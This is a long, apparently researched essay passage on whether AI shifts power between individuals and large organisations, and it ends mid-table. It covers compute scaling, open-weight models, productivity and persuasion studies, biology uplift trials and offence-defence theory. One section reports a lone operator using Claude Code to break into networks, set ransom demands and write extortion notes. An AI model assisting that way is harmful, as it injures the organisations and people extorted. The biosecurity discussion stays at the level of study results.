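Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applied Orwell's distinction to chatbots in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025). ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in November 2022, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build such a system. By August 2025 he found this much less clear, because more companies could build good models and developers had compressed some of them enough to do useful work on a local computer.

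Computers were once expensive machines for large organisations, but later became cheap enough for individuals to own. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI-safety researcher, describes how many people on the left in the 1960s associated computers with the military, when they were large machines made by companies such as IBM. Hobbyists in California believed that small, cheap computers could free people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II. The essay notes that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, because developers improve their models by using more computing power, data and electricity. But it argues that this doesn't have to determine who controls the results, since voters and legislators can decide how much efficiency to give up for individual freedom.

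Quigley's tests give different results for using a model and for training one. An ordinary person can pay for a chatbot subscription out of a month's wages and learn to use it in an afternoon. Training a frontier model requires specialists. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the chips and energy for training GPT-4 had cost OpenAI about $40 million, and that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

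Paying for access is also different from owning the tool. Winchester could not disable a rifle after selling it, but an AI company can close a customer's account, refuse particular requests and keep a record of what people ask. Stanley compares this power to that of the few credit-card networks, which have blocked payments to journalists whom officials disliked. Open-weight models are much more like the rifle, because their developers cannot take them back, but the largest need far more memory than a home computer has.

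Finally, Quigley's rifle owner had the best weapon available, but the public may have only the second-best AI model. A government also needed a thousand people to fire a thousand rifles, whereas a government with enough chips can run a million copies of a model without recruiting anyone.

### A million times the compute

When two sides have the same model but one has a million times as much compute, how much more that side can achieve depends on how results grow with compute. If results grow in proportion to compute, the side with more compute achieves a million times as much. If they grow as compute to the power 0.1, it achieves only about four times as much (1,000,000^0.1 ≈ 3.98).

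| Exponent | Advantage from a million times the compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times |
| 0.23 | 24 times |
| 0.1 | 4 times |
| 0.05 | 2 times |

The right exponent depends on the job. It is close to 1 when the work consists of many separate tasks. For example, a million copies of a model can read a million people's letters in the time one copy takes to read one person's. Adding copies stops helping once there are no letters left to read. For a single task, such as checking one person's contract, the millionth copy adds almost nothing.

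Many attempts at the *same* problem fall in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open-weight model a set of real software faults to repair. It repaired 16 per cent of them with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent at least once with 250 attempts at each. So 250 times the computing gave 3.5 times the results, an exponent of about 0.23. Automatic tests showed which attempts had worked. Many important questions, such as whether a rival will honour a treaty, have no such test, so extra attempts help less.

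Extra compute can also go into training a better model. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as training compute to the power 0.05, so a million times the compute halves the error. Halving the error may turn a system that cannot write a working program into one that can, even though it sounds like a tiny gain. There is no simple way to work out from the formula how useful a model will be.

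Small differences in skill can also decide a contest. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AI systems to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A system with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three, which is a decisiveness of 1 in Hirshleifer's formula, with compute as the effort. This pattern can't hold forever, because more compute doesn't help a system that already plays perfectly. If it did hold up to a million times the compute, the player with that advantage would almost never lose.

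The value of a lead in compute, like that of a lead in AI ability, depends on how decisive the fighting is. With an exponent of 0.1, the side with a million times the compute gets 67 per cent of the prize if m is 0.5 and 98 per cent if m is 3. Nobody has measured the exponent or m for a real conflict between two sides using AI, and the experiments with software faults and board games cover much less than a millionfold range of compute.

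These results suggest that a large advantage in compute matters most for watching, persuading or administering whole populations, where each person is a separate task. It matters less for legal or medical advice, where one good answer is enough. A ruler with a vast data centre may therefore get only slightly better answers than a citizen does, but be able to deal with far more people at once.

### Prices and open-weight models

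The price of AI with a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, a nearly 300-fold drop. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

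These price falls help people who need a particular ability, even if others have it too, but they do not make the best model cheap. An AI agent that works on a problem for hours may use thousands of times as many tokens as a chatbot answering one question, so a difficult job can become more expensive even as the price per token falls.

Open-weight models have followed the best closed models fairly closely. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by three-quarters. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than 2,500 dollars could run models that matched, on standard tests, the best models in the world from six to twelve months earlier. A person in a rich country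 could buy that card with a year's savings, so it meets Quigley's test.

Test scores probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can tune a small model to do well on familiar tests, but it may do worse on a long, unfamiliar job. The comparison also uses public release dates. If a company has been using its model internally for six months before release, a public lag of three months means outsiders are nine months behind.

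Open-weight models also depend on large organisations, which spend millions of dollars on training and then give the result away, perhaps to weaken a competitor or attract customers to another service. If they stop, the public can keep the models already released but has no right to new ones. *All Watched Over* raises the concern that the United States is falling behind in open-weight AI while closed models face more restrictions. In the Nepali Times, the political scientist Ian Bremmer describes engineers and activists in Taiwan who hope to keep advanced AI out of the hands of both companies and the state. They are building a publicly developed model, but on top of one from DeepSeek, a company in authoritarian China.

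### Chips and unreleased models

The number of copies of an AI a group can run depends on its chips, and ownership of the largest collections of chips has become more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 large computing systems for AI. Companies owned 40 per cent of the computing power in the study in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities shrank. About three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. These shares are approximate because the researchers estimated that their list covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

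The largest system on the list was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. In March 2025 it had 200,000 chips, had cost about 7 billion dollars and used as much electricity as 250,000 households. Its owner had at least 200,000 times as much computing power as someone with one gaming card, so the example's ratio of a million is plausible. But Colossus also has paying customers, and a person can rent a small part of such a system for an hour. Renting narrows the gap for short tasks, if the owner allows it.

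Developers can withhold their strongest models, but two cases suggest that others may soon match them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. By August two Brown University graduates had built and published a copy, and OpenAI released the full version in November. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. That November, DeepSeek published an open-weight model that it claimed had reached the same level.

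In both cases, a company had announced the ability, so competitors knew it was possible, and in mathematics they could check their progress against published problems. They would have neither advantage if a company kept its model secret. GPT-2 was also cheap to copy, whereas only a few organisations could afford to copy a system that cost a billion dollars to train. Restrictions can have other aims, such as giving defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same model. Exclusive access could also enable the insider coups that Tom Davidson worries about.

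### Does access spread, or do a few stay ahead?

People who expect access to spread argue that software is hard to contain. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) contrast AI development with the Manhattan Project, which was one centralised programme under tight government control. AI researchers can get much of what they need from published code and ordinary commercial computing. Oesch and colleagues expect determined countries to catch up with the leaders, perhaps faster than they did with nuclear weapons, and small states to use "good-enough" AI against much larger ones.

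They also expect the leading powers to keep improving their best systems, creating two tiers of AI. Bremmer is more pessimistic. He thinks the early internet dispersed power, but that control of data later concentrated it again in governments and large technology companies, and that closed AI models are continuing this trend. He sees widely used open-source models as the way out, although they would also help people who want to do harm.

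Much of this disagreement is about whether a weaker AI system is good enough. Some tasks, such as translating a manual or repairing a known fault, require a fixed level of ability, so a group that is a year behind can do them a year later than the leaders. In a contest, the group may never have a good enough system, because its opponent's system improves too. An old model might help someone escape a surveillance system of its own generation but be useless against a new one. So even if the average lag is short, individuals could gain a lot while the leaders keep a lasting advantage.

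If access to the strongest AI is spreading, new organisations should keep producing top-tier models even as training costs rise. Within months, outsiders should match abilities that developers withhold, including ones that nobody announced in advance. Models that people can run on their own hardware should become reliable at long jobs, and renting a thousand copies should be as easy for a small firm as for a ministry.

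If access to the best systems is staying with a few organisations, the delay between a developer's first internal use of a model and its release would probably grow. Fewer companies would publish the weights of their strongest models, and those that sell access would screen customers more strictly or reserve some abilities for governments and large firms. The leaders would also get much more out of the same model than ordinary users do, because they can run it for longer and in more copies. Public rankings would miss this advantage, since they usually compare models rather than the number of copies users can afford to run.

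## What one person or a small team can do with AI so far

A strong AI model's test scores are a poor guide to what people achieve with it. Since 2024 researchers have run experiments in which individuals with AI did work that companies usually give to teams, and there are also real-world examples from companies and criminals. Most of this evidence compares a person who has AI with people who don't. The balance of power also depends on how much large organisations gain from the same tools, which few studies measure.

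### One person against a pair

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant, and asked them to develop ideas for real products in a one-day workshop. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals.

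Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and took about 16 per cent less time than one person without it.

Researchers working alone without AI mostly proposed technical ideas, while commercial staff mostly proposed commercial ones. Both groups proposed a mixture when they used AI, which seems to have replaced some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed.

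This experiment also gave AI to both individuals and pairs, which is rare. The pairs' lead over individuals shrank from 0.24 to 0.02 when everyone had AI. However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas that ranked in the top tenth, which may matter more than the average in a contest where only the best idea wins. The workshop lasted one day and ended with proposals rather than finished products.

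Larger groups may keep more of their advantage. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) reports an experiment with 435 people, mostly working professionals, in 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account and some had an account for each member. Teams with AI did better than teams without it, but those with an account for each member did no better than those sharing one. One person with AI matched a team without AI but did worse than a team with it.

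### One engineer and 64 agents

In software, one person has used AI to do the work of a group. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code that people download more than 22 million times a month. He wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents did this in 11 days in May 2026.

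Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once on more than 535,000 lines of code. One copy wrote each piece, and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. When he found one, he changed the copies' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, or roughly 690 working days between them.

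The agents needed some coordination. About two minutes after Sumner set them to work on the whole program, they began interfering with one another's unfinished files. He solved this by forbidding certain commands and splitting the agents into four groups with separate working copies. A human team would probably have made fewer such mistakes, but its manager could not have reorganised it so quickly.

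The translated program passed the existing tests on all six platforms. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since repaired, and 128 older bugs that the new version fixes. Sumner also says that Anthropic had already switched to the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked this claim independently and found a version of Bun that was not yet on general release in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is consistent with the claim.

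Sumner had advantages that most individuals lack, though. He worked for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude, because it had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the public did not yet have. The work would have cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's normal prices, which few people could risk on an experiment. The estimate of three engineers for a year is Sumner's own, and nobody has tried the translation by hand.

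The task suited AI unusually well. The old program specified almost exactly what the new one had to do, and its tests made more than a million separate checks, so the agents could check their work without asking anyone. People had built the old program and its tests over several years, and a lone programmer with an idea for a new product would have neither.

### More code than finished products

Gains in ordinary software work are smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting.

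The company reached the goal, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The requests also became larger on average, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. When the researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average increases from adopting AI of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

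The researchers regard their results as an upper bound, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and paid for as much of it as its engineers wanted. Other studies have found anything from a 19 per cent slowdown among experienced open-source developers to a 56 per cent speed-up on isolated tasks.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so there were twice as many per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while an AI system reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but some faults take years to appear.

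*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI coding tools affected software releases and usage, as well as the amount of code written. Among more than 100,000 developers, tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. The total gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But releases rose by only about 30 per cent, according to a summary MIT Sloan published in September 2026. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

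An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found an even smaller effect on output. It estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but had raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a weak-link model, in which the steps that people still do hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Let A be the amount of AI effort and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output is

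Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Ten times as much AI effort raises output to about 1.26, and an unlimited amount gives about the same, because output can't exceed the cube root of 2 while H stays at 1. If a second person puts in as much effort as the first, output with ten times the AI effort rises to 2.51. In this model, a person with unlimited AI produces about one and a quarter times as much as a person without it, and a hundred people with AI still produce a hundred times as much as one person with AI.

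The model would underestimate what individuals can do if AI also took over the steps that people do now. In Sumner's project, AI took over most of the reviewing, and output per person was far more than 1.26 times the usual amount. So how much one person can do depends heavily on whether a machine can check the result.

The usage figures may also be flat because people have only so many hours a day for apps, which better AI would not change. If every developer can produce twice as many apps, the apps compete for the same attention, and the average developer gains no influence.

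### Out-arguing the experts

In written conversation, AI already persuades people better than the most skilled humans that researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

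| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement caused by the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap with the AI but did not close it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

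The AI's main advantage was speed. It answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups that made more factual claims were more persuasive, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones.

In a fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

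When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations over a career, and one person with enough computing power could run that many in a day. But the participants were paid, and finding 10,000 voters who will chat to a stranger for a quarter of an hour without pay is much harder. Parties, companies and governments can reach more people than a lone activist with the same AI because they already have mailing lists, advertising budgets and well-known names.

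Hackenburg and colleagues think AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, or help those who are already powerful. They add that even if everyone had equal access to the models, the companies that build them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The experiments did not put two AI systems on opposite sides of an argument, as would normally happen if both sides of an election campaign used them.

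### Extortion by one operator

Evidence about criminal use of AI comes mainly from companies that detect it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single operator had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The operator threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, examined the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

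A criminal group would normally divide these jobs among several people. Anthropic's account therefore supports the idea that AI can supply skills for which a lone plotter once had to recruit others. But it does not show how many victims paid, or how much the operator could have done without AI. The operator also depended on Anthropic, which could read the requests and closed the accounts when it discovered them.

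In February 2026, Amazon described a broader but shallower campaign. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited skills had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls (the devices that guard the edge of a network) in over 55 countries. The attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually abandoned well-protected networks for easier ones. AI let them attack far more targets, but does not seem to have let them defeat competent defenders.

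These cases can't reliably show how much AI helps attackers on average. The reports leave out attackers nobody noticed and the many people who asked an AI for help and got nowhere. An AI company also sees only what happens on its own service, so it would miss someone who used an open-weight model at home. The cases also don't show whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

### Novices in a laboratory

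A lone attacker with a biological weapon could do much more harm than a burglar or an extortionist, so researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

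The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), not a significant difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, however, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant, and they tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that those models did not have a huge effect, but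 it is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored an average of 22 per cent on one difficult virology test, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. The novices may not have known what to ask or which answers to trust.

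The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A common explanation is that physical work requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practising. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed transcripts from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another obstacle. They also report that models' advice on lab work had become more accurate by 2026. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with newer models could have a different result.

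Nobody appears to have published such a trial yet. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI developer Reflection wrote that its own laboratory trials were at an early stage. It also reported a small planning exercise in which novices used either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the exercise compared two models, it did not measure how much either adds to an internet search.

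Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker could spend years on the project or recruit someone with training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the trial, says it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

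### How much do large organisations gain?

To find out whether AI shifts power from organisations to individuals, researchers would need to measure what a person and an organisation can each achieve with and without AI. An experiment that doesn't test an organisation with AI can't show whether the individual has gained relative to the organisation, even if AI helps the individual a lot.

The Procter & Gamble experiment included all four measurements, but its larger "organisation" had only two members. The teams in the 2024 study had at most five. A study by He and colleagues measured AI's effect at a company with hundreds of engineers, but did not compare the company with people working alone. Comparing their estimate of 1.46 times with Sumner's 11 days would be misleading because the tasks were so different. A large company can also run a project like Sumner's, as Anthropic did, and can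 afford several at once.

Studies of harmful uses also lack this comparison. Hong and colleagues tested beginners, while a state weapons programme employs experts. According to GovAI's note, studying experts will require new kinds of trial. AI might help beginners more because they have more to learn, or it might help experts more because they recognise wrong answers and already have working laboratories.

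Some of He and colleagues' results suggest how the gains from AI could differ between newcomers and established companies. Spending on Claude Code rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer a month in less than a year, which a company can afford more easily than a hobbyist. An established company also has more people to review what AI produces. But adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 and by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If those two figures held for both, a newcomer with no old code would increase its output by about 29 per cent relative to a company with only old code (1.44 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.29). The newer collections also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain.

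## Attack and defence: can AI protect the weak?

The biology trial and the extortion reports were about what AI adds to an attack, but defenders can use AI too. Whether a weak party becomes safer depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on whether the weak party can afford the defence.

The offence–defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a village could hold off a kingdom, while at 1 to 100 even a village could overcome the kingdom's defences.

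The balance between attack and defence measures whose effort counts for more. It is separate from decisiveness, the m in Hirshleifer's formula, which measures how much a lead in effort counts. Suppose m is 1 and each unit of effort in defence is worth three in attack. An attacker who matches the defender's effort then gets a quarter of the prize instead of half.

The balance between attack and defence depends on the kind of attack. A small group could not conquer Berlin, but it could black out part of the city by setting a fire.

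### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why even peaceful countries may threaten one another. A householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without alarming the neighbours. Countries often lack such options, because many of the things that make one country safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could threaten German trade and colonies. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them.

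Jervis argues that the severity of this dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. The other is whether countries can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful countries arm, alarm one another and may strike first | Countries still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe at once |
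| Arms look different | Peaceful countries can recognise one another, but an aggressor can do great harm | Safest: countries can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

How easily a party can be destroyed also matters. Jervis thinks anarchy among countries is milder than Hobbes's state of nature because countries can survive heavy damage, whereas people are easy to kill. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has reason to join a larger unit or to attack at the slightest provocation. For the same reason, he expects a world of small states to suffer more from anarchy than a world of large ones. A world where individuals had to protect themselves would presumably suffer most.

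AI makes it harder to tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A system that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing them and for breaking in, so a rival who sees a government buy one learns little about that government's intentions. Published repairs are much easier to recognise as defensive.

Some scholars doubt that either variable is so informative. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful offence–defence balance. He notes that the school known as offensive realists holds that defensive arms cannot reliably signal peaceful aims, because aggressors have good reason to hide their intentions.

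A larger advantage for attack can sometimes leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. A short war may do little damage to a state that survives it, but individuals may still die in it.

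### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Nobody could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

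He starts from the premise that, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's next premise is that this happens in a world in the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

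When enough people get the means, some of them will belong to this residual. Bostrom therefore concludes that devastation is extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In this argument, a weapon's destructiveness can make up for its being harder to make, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a disease that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

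The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let p be the chance that one person with access uses the weapon successfully in a given year, and n the number of people with access. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, an invented figure, the results are:

| People with access | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in ten years |
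|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

Ordinary policing would not be enough for the cases at the bottom of the table. If the police stopped 99 per cent of attacks, the yearly risk from a million people would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one attack in a century would still be 63 per cent. This is why Bostrom thinks that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance. He sees limited promise in the alternatives of restricting technology and changing people's motives. Narrower measures could still help against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines.

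### From being able to attack to attacking

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but a war or an ideology can affect many of them at once. Suppose nobody wants to use the weapon in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth everyone is ten times as likely to use it as in the table. A million people still carry out one attack a year on average, but the chance that a given year has any attack falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. This clustering reduces the danger if a single attack would be fatal, as with the disease. If each attack destroys one city, ten in the same year may do more damage than ten spread over a decade, because fewer places are left to send help. Bostrom expects imitation, since the first attack would show everyone that such a thing was possible.

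People with access to a weapon also differ from the general population. If using it requires years of training, most people with the skill also have careers and families, and their employers may have vetted them. But if anyone can get the weapon with some effort, people who want to do harm are more likely to make that effort.

The chance p that a given person uses the weapon successfully depends on several steps. If one person in 10,000 wants to use the weapon, one in ten of those tries, and one in ten of those succeeds, p is one in a million. An AI model that made every attempt succeed would multiply p by ten, but it would not change how many people want to use the weapon. Many arguments about dangerous AI cover only the last step, whether an attempt succeeds.

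Airline pilots offer a rough check on the one-in-a-million figure, since any of them could kill everyone on board. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on the plane. Such crashes seem to happen once or twice a decade. If about 250,000 pilots fly airliners, each pilot's yearly chance of deliberately crashing is between one in 2.5 million and one in 1.25 million. So one in a million is not absurd, even for a group that has to pass medical checks. But crashing a plane is much easier than making a weapon, and someone willing to kill 150 people may not want to kill billions.

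Some organised groups have had larger ambitions. Bostrom points out that both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks failed, and its 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo killed more than a dozen people. Its members had the motive and the resources, so the main limit on the number of deaths was technical difficulty, which AI might reduce.

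### Too little restraint or too much

Bostrom's remedy could be dangerous too, because whoever ran a system that watched everyone would have enormous power over them. In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy, which fails to protect people from one another, and extreme hierarchy, which fails to protect them from their rulers. He also argues that technology has enlarged the area within which people need to avoid both.

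This explains why people could live with anarchy in one age but not in the next. According to a review on the site *The Long View*, Deudney calls the state of nature the "First Anarchy", in which everyone is intolerably vulnerable to everyone else. People responded by forming governments with those who could easily reach and kill them. Countries that were far apart could still live without a common authority. Nuclear missiles ended the safety of distance, so Deudney concludes that countries now need some form of world government that restrains them all and is itself restrained.

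Deudney's model for such an arrangement is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states had given up too much independence to be separate countries, but the federal government had no monopoly on force. He calls this middle condition "negarchy". The American example is only partly encouraging, because the arrangement lasted 74 years but ended in a civil war.

A review from the Carnegie Council objects that Deudney does not make clear how a world government would come about. Creating one might take a great deal of violence or produce a rigid hierarchy, the two things his theory is meant to prevent.

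AI could make Deudney's argument about countries apply to individuals too. If a person could kill people on another continent as easily as next door, everyone would be back in something like the First Anarchy, but exposed to attack from eight billion people. By the same reasoning, better defences could make anarchy bearable again without any new authority, because it is intolerable when people are so vulnerable.

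### When both sides spend more

Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when some protective technology becomes affordable. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains how this could happen even if attackers get every new tool that defenders get.

Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as effective. They point to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border but did not extend along the Belgian one, apparently in part to save money. Germany exploited this gap in its successful invasion in 1940.

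Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The number that only the attacker knows about is then, on average,

A × (N − D)/N

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Left to the attacker, if both make the same effort | Left to the attacker, if he makes twice the effort |
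|---|---|---|
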